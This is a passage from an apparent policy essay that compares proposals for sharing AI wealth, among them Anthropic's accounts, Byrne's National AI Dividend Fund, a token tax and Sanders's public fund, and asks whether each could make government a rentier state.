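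Anthropic accepts that the accounts would grow too slowly to replace lost wages soon. If unemployment reached 10 percent, its plan would rely on longer unemployment insurance and other temporary support. If AI became a broad substitute for workers, the options include new taxes, public investment funds and a universal basic income, according to Schmalbach, a software developer who summarised the framework on his blog. So the plan protects people's money best while the sums are small, because once most people lived on the payments, much of the money could come from programmes that a later Congress could cut.

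Amodei proposes the same combination in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework. He would fund a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains, and he mentions universal capital accounts as another option. In January he had written that democracy depends on the economy needing the whole population. In June he defends income support on the grounds that fast growth should create "the tax base for shared prosperity", but he does not ask why a government with that tax base would keep sharing the revenue.

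Amodei does address accountability elsewhere in the same essay. He fears that an automated drone army might obey unlawful orders, and wants autonomous weapons to be subject to courts, legislation and senior human officers. No shareholding could remove that danger. If soldiers' ability to refuse orders matters as much as the history suggests, these controls may do more for accountability than his economic proposals, provided someone could make the machines comply.

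### A dividend for hosting data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) describes it as a permanent public fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help a company create value. It would build on an existing state fund that invests in AI.

Byrne argues for sharing AI wealth on grounds of growth and public support rather than accountability. He wants to speed AI up because he thinks Britain needs it to raise productivity, and he fears an American-style revolt against data centres. In a poll he cites, 65 percent of the British public thought the economic benefits of AI would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 percent thought they would be shared fairly. He hopes that giving the public a visible share would win their trust.

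The British state can bargain with access to the grid, because data centres need electricity. Byrne reports that 315 projects have applied for grid connections, on top of at least 500 data centres already operating, and that Microsoft received connection dates as late as 2033. Companies can move profits abroad more easily than they can find another source of electricity, so Britain might be able to charge for a quick connection even though it hosts few leading AI companies.

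The fund would also give the government a reason to approve data centres that local people didn't want. A national dividend could persuade voters elsewhere to support overriding the town that gets the noise and the pylons. The town would lose its veto and get a payment instead, which might be a fair exchange.

The dividend would be hard to protect in Britain. No parliament can bind a later one, so a simple majority could cut the dividend or spend the fund. Voters would be the main safeguard, as they are in Norway.

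### A tax on AI use

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax. AI models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, often parts of words, and companies commonly charge by the number of tokens a customer uses. With a 10 percent tax, a company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The cloud provider that ran the model would check the token count. If it couldn't, it would charge a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings.

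The government of the country where people used the AI would collect the tax, wherever the company kept its models or booked its profits. This would help countries with no AI companies of their own.

Irwin and colleagues make the argument from oil states more directly than any other sponsor of a wealth-sharing plan. They want legislation, such as a token tax, passed before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. They exaggerate when they write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Oman's health record alone shows that oil rulers can treat people much better than that.

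Their reasoning has a bigger problem. A government that had stopped caring about its citizens would still want money, so it would have every reason to pass a token tax, but it might refuse to spend the proceeds on the public. The case for acting early is therefore a case for settling early how the money will be used, which a tax alone doesn't do. By their own argument, a token tax that raised a great deal would give the government the kind of income they fear.

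The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would limit this danger because it would apply only to final use. If customers bore the cost, the government would still need people who could afford AI services. But sales from one business to another would be exempt, so that companies didn't pay tax on their inputs. This would leave out much of the AI that replaces workers. Suppose a country spends $100 billion a year on AI, and businesses account for $80 billion of it. A 10 percent tax would raise at most $2 billion, and a bank that had replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on that AI.

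### Could a public fund create a rentier state?

Supporters of public funds often praise them for raising money without taxing anyone. The Fulcrum, an American political website, says a well-designed fund could pay for health care, housing and pensions "all without using taxpayer dollars". LPE Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, published a defence of Sanders's tax that recommends selling some of the shares regularly for general revenue and using the fund to support government borrowing. The same features that would help a finance minister also make a rentier state possible.

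How far a fund would free the government from taxpayers depends on how much of the income the government keeps. Let $F$ be the fund's value, $k$ the fraction of a 5 percent annual payout that goes to the government's own budget, and $T$ its revenue from everything else. The fund then supplies this share of the budget:

$$\frac{0.05\,kF}{0.05\,kF+T}.$$

The federal government collects about $5.2 trillion a year. If it kept the whole payout from Sanders's $7 trillion fund ($k=1$), the fund would supply about 6 percent of its revenue. To match the roughly 30 percent that Norway gets from oil, the fund would have to grow to about $45 trillion. If automation also halved other tax revenue, $22 trillion would be enough. But if the whole payout went to citizens ($k=0$), a fund of any size would supply none of the government's revenue.

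Under Sanders's bill, Congress would choose $k$ every year. Congress would be most tempted to raise $k$ when tax revenue fell, which is also when people would most need the cash. Alaska's legislators faced that choice after 2015 and kept more of the money.

Sanders proposes an independent commission to guard against political control. It might keep a president from using the shares to reward friends or punish critics. But the commission would control votes and investments, not how the money is divided, so it couldn't stop Congress from keeping the entire payout.

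Automatic dividends would address this more directly. A scholar of sovereign wealth funds writes in Fortune (2026) that laws typically define when and why money can leave such funds. Congress could write a standing appropriation, as it has for Social Security, so that payments continued unless a new law stopped them. Both chambers would normally have to vote for a cut and the president would have to sign it, whereas under Sanders's text one chamber could end the payments by doing nothing. A standing appropriation could also be stronger than Alaska's dividend, because Alaska's constitution requires the legislature to approve the money each year and the federal constitution does not. It would still be an ordinary law that Congress could repeal, and inflation could erode a fixed payment without any vote.

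Non-voting or passive shares, as in the Intel deal, would keep politicians out of the boardroom. They wouldn't make the government less dependent on AI revenue, because it could still spend the dividends. The government would also lose the chance to use votes as a check on the companies, which is half of what Sanders wants.

Putting the shares into personal accounts would do more to keep the government accountable than any of these. Axios mentions Trump Accounts as one possible place to hold the stakes OpenAI has discussed. If Sanders's $7 trillion went into accounts for everyone, each American would own about $20,000 of shares, and the government would have to tax the dividends to get any of the money. People would still need limits on selling, trustees they could replace, and courts that protected their property.

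The table compares the plans on the four tests. Where a sponsor has proposed only an outline, the result depends on the law that would create the plan.

| Plan | Who owns the assets? | Who votes the shares? | Who can stop the payments? | Would government depend on AI revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Treasury | Commission appointed by the president | Congress, by not appropriating the money | Little at first; heavily if the fund grew and Congress kept the income |
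| OpenAI's public wealth fund | A public fund | Depends on its law | Congress, by changing the law | Little, if citizens got the returns |
| Trump's proposed stakes | Undecided | Undecided; mostly with the board at Intel | No payment defined yet | Little, but it would gain from the companies' growth |
| Trump Accounts (in force) | Each child | Usually fund managers | Congress can end new deposits; taking existing money is harder | No |
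| Anthropic's wider accounts | Each account holder | Depends on the law | As for Trump Accounts | No |
| Amodei's income support | Nobody; it is a payment | No shares | Congress | Yes, if taxes on AI companies paid for it |
| Byrne's dividend fund | A public fund | Depends on its law | A majority in parliament | Depends on its size and how much the government kept |
| Token tax | Nobody; it is a tax | No shares | No payment to citizens guaranteed | Increasingly, as people used more AI |
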